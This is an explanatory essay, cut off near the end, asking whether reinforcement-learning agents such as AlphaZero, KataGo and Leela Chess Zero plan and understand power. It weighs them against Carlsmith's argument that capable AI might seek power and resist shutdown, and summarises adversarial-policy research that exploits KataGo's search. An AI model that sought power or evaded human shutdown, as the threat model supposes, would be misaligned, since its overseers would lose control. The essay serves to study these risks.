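# Do deep reinforcement-learning agents plan, and do they understand power? AlphaZero, MuZero and their successors tested against a definition of dangerous AI

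## The definition and how to apply it to a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that its later actions earn more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that adjusts is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of tunable weights. Programs trained this way have beaten the strongest human Go players, and AI companies now use the same method to further train language models.

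These agents matter to a debate about AI risk because they are among the best-studied machines that plausibly make plans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) examined the argument that AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. The argument concerns only systems that are very capable, plan using a model of the world, and represent in that model the effects of gaining or losing power. Carlsmith gave brief and sometimes openly tentative opinions on several existing agents. Whether those opinions are right depends on how each agent works.

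### Reinforcement learning in outline

At each step, an agent takes an action in some state, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. In chess, the state is the position on the board, the action is a legal move, and the reward is usually zero until the game ends. In some environments the agent can observe only part of the state. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door could come from many places. Such an agent has to rely on a memory of what it has observed.

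The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In Murphy's worked example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. As a rule of thumb, an agent's horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or roughly two seconds at γ = 0.95 and ten steps a second. Training then hardly rewards anything whose benefits come a minute later, which matters for power because its benefits tend to come late.

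A value function estimates the return to expect from a given situation. One common version, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s. These values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks there. An agent can learn from this rule without any description of its surroundings. After every step, it moves its old estimate slightly towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Over many attempts, a distant reward changes the estimates for earlier and earlier states, one step at a time, until the estimate for the starting state reflects it.

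A world model is whatever the agent uses to predict what its actions will lead to. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) uses a narrower engineering sense, in which a model is reversible access to the dynamics of the environment. The agent can return to the same state repeatedly and try different actions, much as a chess player works through variations in the head. Agents with a separate model of this kind are model-based, whether the model is given to them, like the rules of chess, or learned from experience. A model-free agent has no such component, so after each action it must continue from the state it has reached.

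An agent stands at a fork in a maze. The left corridor leads to a reward of 1 in 15 steps, and the right corridor leads to the same reward in 17. A model-based agent simulates both walks and compares them. A simple model-free agent has learned a number for each corridor, 0.86 for left and 0.84 for right, and takes the larger. Both agents turn left, so we can't tell them apart by watching them. If someone then blocks the left corridor, the model-based agent turns right on the next attempt once its model includes the wall. The model-free agent keeps turning left until repeated failures lower the 0.86 below 0.84.

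The labels "model-based" and "model-free" describe what engineers built into an agent. A large network built without a model may still have learned to compute something like one during training. The label "model-free" would then describe its design correctly but be a poor guide to its behaviour.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith calls the systems that worry him APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

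For Carlsmith, a system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when performed at a high level, bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems may share the work, as long as together they more or less fully automate it. This standard is lower than human-level ability at every task, and Carlsmith concedes that it is imprecise and covers some systems that might not be dangerous. Skill at games still doesn't qualify, because a program that plays Go better than every human gains no power outside the game.

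Agentic planning means making plans from a model of the world and carrying them out in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith's standard case is a human who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or who works out the safest way to cut down a tree before starting. He divides this kind of thinking into modeling how actions cause outcomes and selecting the actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria. A weather simulation predicts outcomes but doesn't select actions. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove, which Carlsmith compares to a simple if-then rule, produces a good outcome without predicting it.

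A planner is strategically aware if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real world. He uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many different agents reach many different goals in a given environment. He offers two test questions: what would happen if the system had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off? A strategically aware planner has models that would let it answer about as well as humans can, and it plans with those same models. He adds that strategic awareness comes in degrees.

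The argument is that an agent will seek power because power helps with whatever else it is pursuing. He needs this last condition because that reasoning can shape a system's behaviour only if the system represents power, or does something equivalent, and plans with the representation.

### How close is close enough?

Carlsmith is permissive about what counts as having a model and selecting by it. People dispute whether even humans really run this two-part procedure. He sets the dispute aside, because treating people as planners does predict what they do, at least some of the time. Machines get the same treatment. Any algorithm and any form of internal representation will do, provided that the result is close enough to the two-part picture to justify the same predictions. (Some rival definitions are stricter and require an internal search.)

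He does not require a planner to contain an explicit objective function, meaning a formula that scores outcomes, or to fit the picture of a machine maximising expected utility. It need not plan all the time or have ongoing goals between tasks, so a system still counts if it plans only after someone gives it a task, and only for a single action. Its objectives may be short-term, complicated, or different from one situation to the next. It may consist of many parts, none of which plans by itself. It need not keep learning after training, and there may be no easy way to tell whether it is planning.

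The definition still excludes thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills. It also excludes a system that merely writes plans, such as a language model that completes the sentence "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan", unless the system chooses its output to promote some objective.

The standard needs to be applied carefully, because Carlsmith excludes thermostats even though supposing that a thermostat aims for a room temperature of 20 degrees predicts its behavior quite well. The natural explanation is that a planning description counts only if it predicts something that a simpler one misses. The rule "switches on below 20 degrees" already covers everything the thermostat does. No comparably short rule describes a strong chess program, and a weaker player's best forecast is often that the program will find the winning move.

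Whether an agent counts as a planner also depends on the range of situations considered. A network that had memorised good replies to a few million chess positions would look just like a planner on those positions but fail on others. Carlsmith's argument is about how systems respond to inputs they meet after deployment, some of which may not have appeared in training, so it depends mostly on predictions about unfamiliar situations. He names muddiness about concepts like planning as one of his top candidates for how such arguments might mislead.

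His verdicts of 2021 were as follows.

| System | Does it plan? | Is it strategically aware? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go program | Yes | No: its models stop at the Go board |
| AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go | Yes | No separate verdict |
| MuZero, which learns a model of the game it plays | Yes | No separate verdict |
| Self-driving cars | Various ones do, on his understanding | He thinks not, but had not investigated |
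| AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft | Open question | No separate verdict |
| GPT-3, a language model | Unclear from its outputs | Only if it plans with suitable models |

AlphaStar carries out complex, flexible strategies over long games, but Carlsmith still declines to infer that it does anything close enough to representing long-term consequences and acting on them. Elsewhere he explains this caution by noting that people often assume a machine that does a task must have the ability humans use to do it. His impression is that such claims have a poor track record. StarCraft may not demand high-level planning, even though one might have expected it to.

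In February 2025, in the second essay of his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", Carlsmith distinguished more sharply between being able to plan and acting because of a plan. He notes that a language model may write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their effects. He also added three conditions to the 2021 definition. The agent must stick to its plan well enough to execute it, its search must include options that involve taking power, and its motivations must reach far enough into the future for it to obtain the power and use it. He thought existing AI agents already planned, acted on their plans and stuck to them "at least in weak forms", but he found it harder to judge whether they considered power-seeking options or had a long enough time horizon.

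### Four questions for each agent

Taken one agent at a time, the definition comes down to four questions:

1. Does the system predict consequences?
2. Does it choose by them?
3. What does its model cover?
4. Does the model include the system itself and the people who can stop it?

Agentic planning consists of prediction and choice, and a system can have one without the other. For example, a network's internal activity might encode a good forecast of the next ten moves while the network chooses its move out of habit, ignoring the forecast.

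Coverage is a matter of degree, and a planner can be excellent within very narrow limits. Coverage is easy to misjudge in games, because many of them contain things that resemble power, such as territory, armies, chips and rivals to eliminate. An agent that models these things is modelling power inside the game. This doesn't show whether it could answer Carlsmith's question about computing power, which concerns the machine that runs the agent.

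Whether the model includes the system itself is a separate question, because even a broad model can leave the system out. A detailed model of the world economy might not include the computer running it or the staff who could switch that computer off. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's strategic awareness with the precondition that some AI systems will have situational awareness, meaning they will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in deployment. The two ideas are closely related but not identical, since a system could know that it is an AI and still have a poor grasp of what more power would do for it.

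Advanced capability gets no question of its own. For agents that only play games the answer is no, however well they play.

### Evidence from behaviour and from inside the network

Skill alone is weak evidence of planning, for the reason that made Carlsmith hesitate over AlphaStar. Changing the agent's circumstances, as in the blocked-corridor example, is a better test. A planner should adapt as soon as its model includes the change, while an agent relying on stored habits should keep following them for a while. But quick adaptation could also come from stored habits, because a network trained on thousands of different mazes may have learned habits general enough to handle blocked corridors.

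Another behavioural test gives the system more computing time. If an agent uses tree search, which means simulating branching sequences of future moves and comparing where they lead, a researcher can let it examine a hundred positions before each move, then a hundred thousand, and measure how much better it plays. An agent that looks up a stored answer would not improve. Improvement therefore suggests that the extra computation helps choose the move. It doesn't prove that the agent is planning, because repeated computation might only be correcting a noisy first guess. A system that fails to improve may have finished planning within its usual time, or training may have done the work in advance, so that the network gives a good action without explicit search. This last possibility is called amortized planning, and it can still count under the close-enough standard.

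Researchers look for evidence inside an agent by examining its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network produces as it processes an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from these activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes, and its experiments showed that the categories a network learns to tell apart become easier to separate linearly with each layer.

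To probe for a plan, a researcher might run an agent through thousands of mazes and record the activations h at one layer, together with a fact about the future, such as whether the agent steps on a certain square within the next ten moves. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive when the agent will visit the square and negative when it won't, and checks the result on mazes not used in the fitting. The probe is deliberately simple, because a powerful classifier could work out the agent's route from a picture of the maze. A weighted sum can do little more than read off what the network has already computed. As a control, the researcher can fit the same probe to the raw input, or to a network with random weights, and measure how much worse it does.

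A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but the network may not use it. An agent that is walking left will probably be further left in ten moves, so a probe might predict its future position from its current direction alone. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the network may store it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

Interventions go further by changing the activations and observing how the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose a probe finds a direction w in the activations that seems to represent "the route goes left". The researcher subtracts a multiple of w from h and runs the rest of the network as usual. If the agent now takes the right-hand route, and a random change of the same size doesn't alter its course, then the network was using that information to choose. The change in behaviour has to be the specific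 one the hypothesis predicts. If the agent just starts bumping into walls, that is little evidence, since damage to almost any part of a network can cause it. Probes therefore mainly test whether a system predicts consequences, while interventions mainly test whether it uses those predictions to choose.

The training set-up is often the easiest evidence to get about what an agent's model covers. A network that starts from random weights and receives only board positions has nothing from which to learn about computers, electricity or human operators, so no probe is needed to establish that it doesn't model them. This inference weakens as the training data broadens. Carlsmith observes that training on large amounts of internet text seems ill suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation. For a system trained that way, one has to test what its model covers, and then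 test separately whether it plans with what it knows.

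## AlphaZero: search with the rules of the game given

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese game related to chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Before each move, it looks ahead through many possible continuations and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. We know that AlphaZero plans without having to probe it, because its engineers wrote the planning procedure and supplied the model of the game that the procedure uses.

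AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and then Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Those versions started from the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It began by playing at random, and after 72 hours of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped features that suited only Go, such as the use of the board's symmetries.

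### Choosing one move

The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability. The value output estimates the final result as a number between −1 and +1, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. AlphaZero uses both outputs to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, although a program could simply play the move with the highest probability.

The search builds a tree in which each branching point is a position and each branch is a move. For every move in the tree it stores a visit count, an average value Q, and a prior P, which is the probability the network gave that move. The tree grows through repeated simulations, and each simulation has four steps:

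1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the search follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds that position, with a branch for every legal move. The rules of the game determine exactly what the position is and which moves are legal.
3. Evaluation. The network reads the new position once. Its policy output supplies the priors for the new branches, and its value output estimates who will win. If the game has ended, the actual result replaces the estimate.
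4. Backup. The search carries this value back along the path it took. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average of all the values found below it. A value that is good for one player counts as bad for the other.

The score in the selection step is:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

The total covers all the moves available in that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have led to good results so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely examined. A move's bonus shrinks as the search visits that move more often.

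Suppose c = 1.25 and the search has made 100 visits, 80 to move A and 20 to move B. A has a Q of 0.50 and a prior of 0.7, while B has a Q of 0.45 and a prior of 0.3.

A: 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.61

B: 0.45 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 10 / 21 ≈ 0.63

The search tries B next, even though A has the better average and the better prior, because B's value is less certain after 20 visits than A's is after 80. If the new position below B has a value of −0.5, B's average falls to about 0.40 and its score to about 0.58, so the search returns to A. If B's average stays at 0.45, B gets two more visits before A's score overtakes B's.

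When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, which here is A. Visit counts are more reliable than Q because a move gets many visits only if it still looks good after repeated evaluation, while a high average may come from one or two evaluations that were too high. In training, AlphaZero picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so it would play A 80% of the time and B 20%. This randomness, along with noise added to the priors, exposes it to positions it would otherwise never reach.

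### Learning from its own search

AlphaZero starts with random weights, so its first searches rest on meaningless guesses. The only reliable information at that stage comes from the ends of games, where the rules settle who won. The program plays both sides of each game, with a search before every move. Each position in a finished game then becomes a training example with two targets. The policy output should match π, the share of visits that the search gave each move, and the value output should match z, the final result of the game. Training reduces this quantity:

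loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

Here v and p are the network's value estimate and move probabilities. In the example above, the network gave A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the search divided its visits 80 to 20, so training pushes the probabilities towards 0.8 and 0.2. If the network estimated the position's value at 0.5 and the player went on to win, the value error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and training nudges the estimate upwards.

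The improved network then guides the next round of searches. Its better priors direct the search to better moves, and its better value estimates make the search's averages more accurate, so the new searches produce better training targets. With each round, the network learns to produce without search some of what it previously needed search to find, which is literally amortized planning.

The target z is the result of the game, with no discount for how far away the end is, so a move on turn 10 gets full credit for a win on turn 150. AlphaZero's objective therefore extends to the end of the game, however long it lasts, but doesn't include anything after it.

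For chess, this process took nine hours and 44 million games, with 800 simulations per move. It was this fast because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. In 100-game matches at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. It beat the shogi champion Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 to 40.

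### How much search adds at play time

Search is the part of AlphaZero that most plainly fits Carlsmith's description of planning, and researchers can measure how much it contributes by switching it off. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues entered two versions of their program in a tournament with five seconds per move. One used the full search, and the other played the move the network gave the highest probability. They rated the players on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

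| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the version without search would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program. Yet the network alone comes within 100 points of the program that beat the European champion. The 2,130-point gap understates the importance of search, because the network was trained on the results of earlier searches.

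AlphaZero also passes the test of extra computing time. Silver and colleagues varied the time AlphaZero and Stockfish had for each move, and AlphaZero gained more from additional time than Stockfish did. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, since its network directs the search towards promising lines of play.

More training can replace some of this search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He saved copies at different stages of training and tested them with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Larger trees substantially improved play. On a 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much computation could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth as much computation at play time. This trade-off held until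 the search had shrunk to a single position.

Jones had not expected one kind of computation to substitute for the other so easily. He reasons that search during play has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices in every position that might arise. Hex has very simple rules, and he cautions that such patterns may not carry over to other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar growth in strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but that finding covers only training, so it doesn't confirm the exchange rate.

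Because more training can make up for less search, playing strength is a poor guide to how an agent works. Of two agents with the same rating, one may search at length while the other relies mostly on what it learned in training. At the extreme, some networks play chess with no search at all.

### Where the search goes wrong

Elo ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a player for which this assumption fails badly, because it beats one of the strongest Go programs in the world but loses to human amateurs.

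Researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It also used tree search, but on KataGo's turns it used KataGo's own network to predict the reply. With about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capture it.

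| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million, a single move can take more than an hour on a good home computer. More search helps, but KataGo still loses most of the games even with an impractical amount of it.

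For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Its search used the exact rules of Go, so it never made an error about which position a move would produce, but it misjudged how good those positions were.

Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero's search works well partly because the network's errors tend to cancel out when averaged over many positions. That requires the errors to differ from one position to the next. If the network overrates every position that contains a ring-shaped group, an average over a thousand of them will be just as wrong as a single estimate. The error disappears only when simulations reach the capture, or an earlier position where the network's evaluation reflects the danger.

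Search inherits the errors of its value function, and because the same network also guides the simulations, a poor policy can keep the search away from the moves that would expose those errors. Suppose the reply that refutes a plan has a prior of 0.001, and the opponent's usual reply has a value of 0.5 for the opponent. AlphaGo Zero gives an unvisited move a Q of 0. With c = 1.25, the refutation scores only 0.125 after 10,000 visits to the position, and the search wouldn't try it until roughly 160,000 visits.

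Other Go programs share these weaknesses. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it, without help from a computer, to beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with each program searching 100,000 positions per move. Wang and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Timbers and colleagues, whose adversary won 90% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that did not search and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulations per move. The replica was probably weaker than KataGo, but the result is more direct evidence that AlphaZero itself has the problem.

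Attempts to repair this weakness have had limited success. KataGo's developers began some of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the repaired program. One won 56% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of May 2024, which was searching 65,536 positions per move. They also trained defenders and attackers in turn for nine rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of its games against the last defender, which used the same amount of search. Replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which has a different design, didn't remove the weakness either.

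Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. If a program trains only against opponents that evaluate positions as it does, training may never correct an error they all share. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which beats strong opponents, from perfect play, which finds an optimal move in every legal position. Self-play made these Go programs superhuman but left them far enough from perfect for an amateurish opponent to exploit.

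KataGo is still planning when it loses these games. It leaves the ring undefended because its estimates rate the ring as safe, much as a traveller with an out-of-date timetable can plan a journey and still miss the train. But the failures limit how well its play can be predicted by treating it as a planner. The prediction that it will find the winning move is reliable in ordinary games but not in these, so anyone predicting its play also has to know what it gets wrong.

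### AlphaZero and the four questions

AlphaZero is the clearest planner of all the agents Carlsmith names. It uses the rules to predict the exact position that follows from any sequence of moves, and its value function to estimate how the game will end from there. It chooses its move from these predictions. The values passed back up the tree guide which positions the search visits next, and AlphaZero picks its move based on the visits. It searches again each turn instead of committing to a whole line of play, but Carlsmith's definition allows planning one action at a time.

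AlphaZero's model covers only a board. For chess, the network receives the placement of the pieces in the last eight positions, the side to move, the move count, castling rights, repetitions, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. That generality belongs to the training method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot take a Go board as input.

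Inside the game, AlphaZero pursues things that resemble power. After three hours of training, its predecessor AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it played with a grasp of influence and territory. No one rewarded it for stones, influence or territory, but they helped it win. This is the mechanism behind Carlsmith's argument, on a very small scale.

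AlphaZero can't plan beyond the board, because its search can only consider what its simulator represents. For example, the positions in its search tree don't include how many processors it has, and no legal move adds one. AlphaZero therefore can't plan to get more computing power, although it plays far better with more and a planner with a wider model might well try to get some. It lacks strategic awareness for the same reason as AlphaGo.

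The only other agent in AlphaZero's model is the opponent, which AlphaZero simulates with its own network, as a copy of itself. The model doesn't include the people who run the program. No simulation could include one of them cutting the power halfway through a game, because in the model a game ends only in the ways its rules provide.

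## Chess networks that choose moves without search

Amortized planning supports search in AlphaZero, but it can also replace search during play. An engine searches a huge number of positions once, and a network learns to reproduce the results. The network then chooses moves without searching. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large one-off cost over many years.

AlphaZero's code includes a search through possible future moves, so it is clear that AlphaZero plans. A network that plays without search has no planning code, only weights, so researchers have to infer from its moves and internal activity whether it does anything similar.

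### Learning from a search engine's answers

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how much of an engine's skill a network can learn. They took positions from 10 million games on the chess website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a later version of the engine AlphaZero beat, to estimate the player's chance of winning with each legal move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, so the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy about 24 years.

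They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict these estimates. This is supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that come with the answer. Unlike AlphaZero, these networks never play games or receive rewards during training.

The network reads a position s and one legal move a, and spreads its prediction over 128 equal ranges of win probability. Its estimate for the move is the average:

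Q(s, a) = Σ z × P(z)

Here z is the win probability that a range represents, and P(z) is the weight the network gives that range. A short program collects Q for each legal move and plays the move with the highest value. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the network runs about that many times per turn. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that predicts Stockfish's move in a single pass, but it was about 250 Elo points weaker even with the same number of training examples. They suspect that the best move alone carries less information than a score.

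The networks played in a tournament against several engines and attempted 10,000 Lichess puzzles, which each require a whole sequence of correct moves.

| Player | Searches during play? | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | No | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
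| AlphaZero, policy output only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy output only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer nearly matches AlphaZero with search on the puzzles, but in games its Elo rating is 171 points below AlphaZero's and 412 below its teacher's. Memorisation can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between the engines, because they are trained differently and receive different amounts of the game's history.

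The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Part of the gap may arise because Lichess ratings come from separate groups, with people mostly playing people and programs mostly playing programs, and because people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on. But strong players who reviewed the games found that most of the losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder in each game, the kind of mistake that searching a few moves ahead would catch.

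The network has other weaknesses that would be unexpected in a planner. Its only input is the current position, so it can't detect that a move is about to repeat a position for the third time, which draws the game. The training data also gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so the network can't distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. When it is winning, it may start one winning sequence, switch to another on the next turn, and eventually draw or even lose.

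Ruoss and colleagues worked around both problems outside the network. If the five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them, so a search engine supplied some of the moves in games already won. In these positions, the network alone does not reliably meet Carlsmith's 2025 condition that an agent must stick to its plan.

One experiment varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights fixed. Networks with two layers solved 54.7% of a smaller puzzle set and networks with 16 layers solved 81.3%, though four layers did worse than two and 32 did no better than 16. Extra layers allow more steps of calculation in sequence, which would help a network work through future moves but would also help it recognise complicated patterns. The experiment doesn't show which of these explains the improvement.

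### Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. Researchers have studied its policy network with search switched off. The network learned to match the results of searches by an earlier Leela network, so it is also a case of amortized planning, but those searches came from self-play.

Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one square to another. This layout makes it easier to look for signs of future moves in the activations, because information about a move tends to be stored with the squares the move involves.

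Jenner, Kapur and colleagues narrowed 900,000 puzzles to about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker Leela network did not, as they report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In one of them, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its decision to move the knight to g6.

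Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they chose a small alteration, such as removing a piece, that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the correct move then became much less likely, Leela must have been using information stored on that square.

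They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the square where the player's next move would land lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 at layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from a square not directly involved averaged only 0.55. In the knight puzzle, the important square was the altered one in early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers, as one would expect if the network considers the rook move and then uses it to choose the knight move.

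Jenner and colleagues tested the route between those squares by ablating attention connections, which means setting them to zero. They found one head that often carried information from the landing square of the player's next move to that of the current move. Ablating this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Ablating the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

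They also found heads whose connections follow the moves of one type of piece, such as the knight or rook. In puzzles with longer solutions, they stopped the matching heads from carrying information out of the square where the next move would land. This hides what the piece could do from there, and it lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect. This is their most persuasive result because the piece isn't on that square yet, so the network seems to be computing what the piece could do after the move.

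Finally, they trained a probe to find the player's next move from the activations. It scores each square y by combining the activations there with those at t, the square where the current move lands:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Training fits the matrices U and V and the constant c. The probe reached 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The selection of puzzles helped accuracy, since Leela had solved all of them and each had a single best line.

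The same selection limits how far the results apply to ordinary play. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The share was 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and they don't have a full account of how it does so.

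### One line or several?

Looking ahead along one line means following a single sequence of moves to see where it leads. Search also follows alternative lines and compares the results. A network that looked ahead only along its first candidate line could confirm or reject that line, but could not compare it with others. Jenner and colleagues tested only for look-ahead along one line.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended their tests. He counts each player's turn as one move, so his "seventh move" is the network's own fourth, counting the one it is about to make. Information about a move was harder to find the further ahead the move was. Probe accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still higher than for a random network, so seven is close to the limit of how far ahead the network represents moves.

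The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified also carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves. It was most active when the opponent captured the player's piece on the square it had just reached and the player's next move landed elsewhere, whether this pattern of squares came at the start of the sequence or later. Reusing one mechanism at different depths looks more like a general procedure than a store of memorised positions. But the network depended on different heads for different patterns, and when all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect.

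To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square where B's first move would land made Leela more likely to choose A, and vice versa. Disrupting the landing square of B's later move often had the same effect, which is stronger evidence of comparison.

This is evidence that Leela represents both lines and that each line supports its own first move. It is weaker evidence of a separate step that compares them, because the probabilities of all legal moves must sum to one, so anything that weakens B automatically helps A. Cruz also found that the head carried information along each line independently. The network may therefore follow a few lines in parallel and compare them only when it turns its scores into probabilities. That would be a shallow form of search,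 much more limited than AlphaZero's, which can add new lines based on what it has found.

Cruz concedes that he can't tell whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. Testing it on chess with modified rules might help to decide, but he leaves that for future work.

### Correct solutions that don't reach the output

Even if Leela does look ahead, the look-ahead does not always decide its moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) found thousands of puzzles where the look-ahead works but does not decide the move.

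A technique called the logit lens shows which move a network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. Applying it to Leela gives a complete chess player at every layer. The player from the second-to-last layer has an Elo rating of 1,670, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

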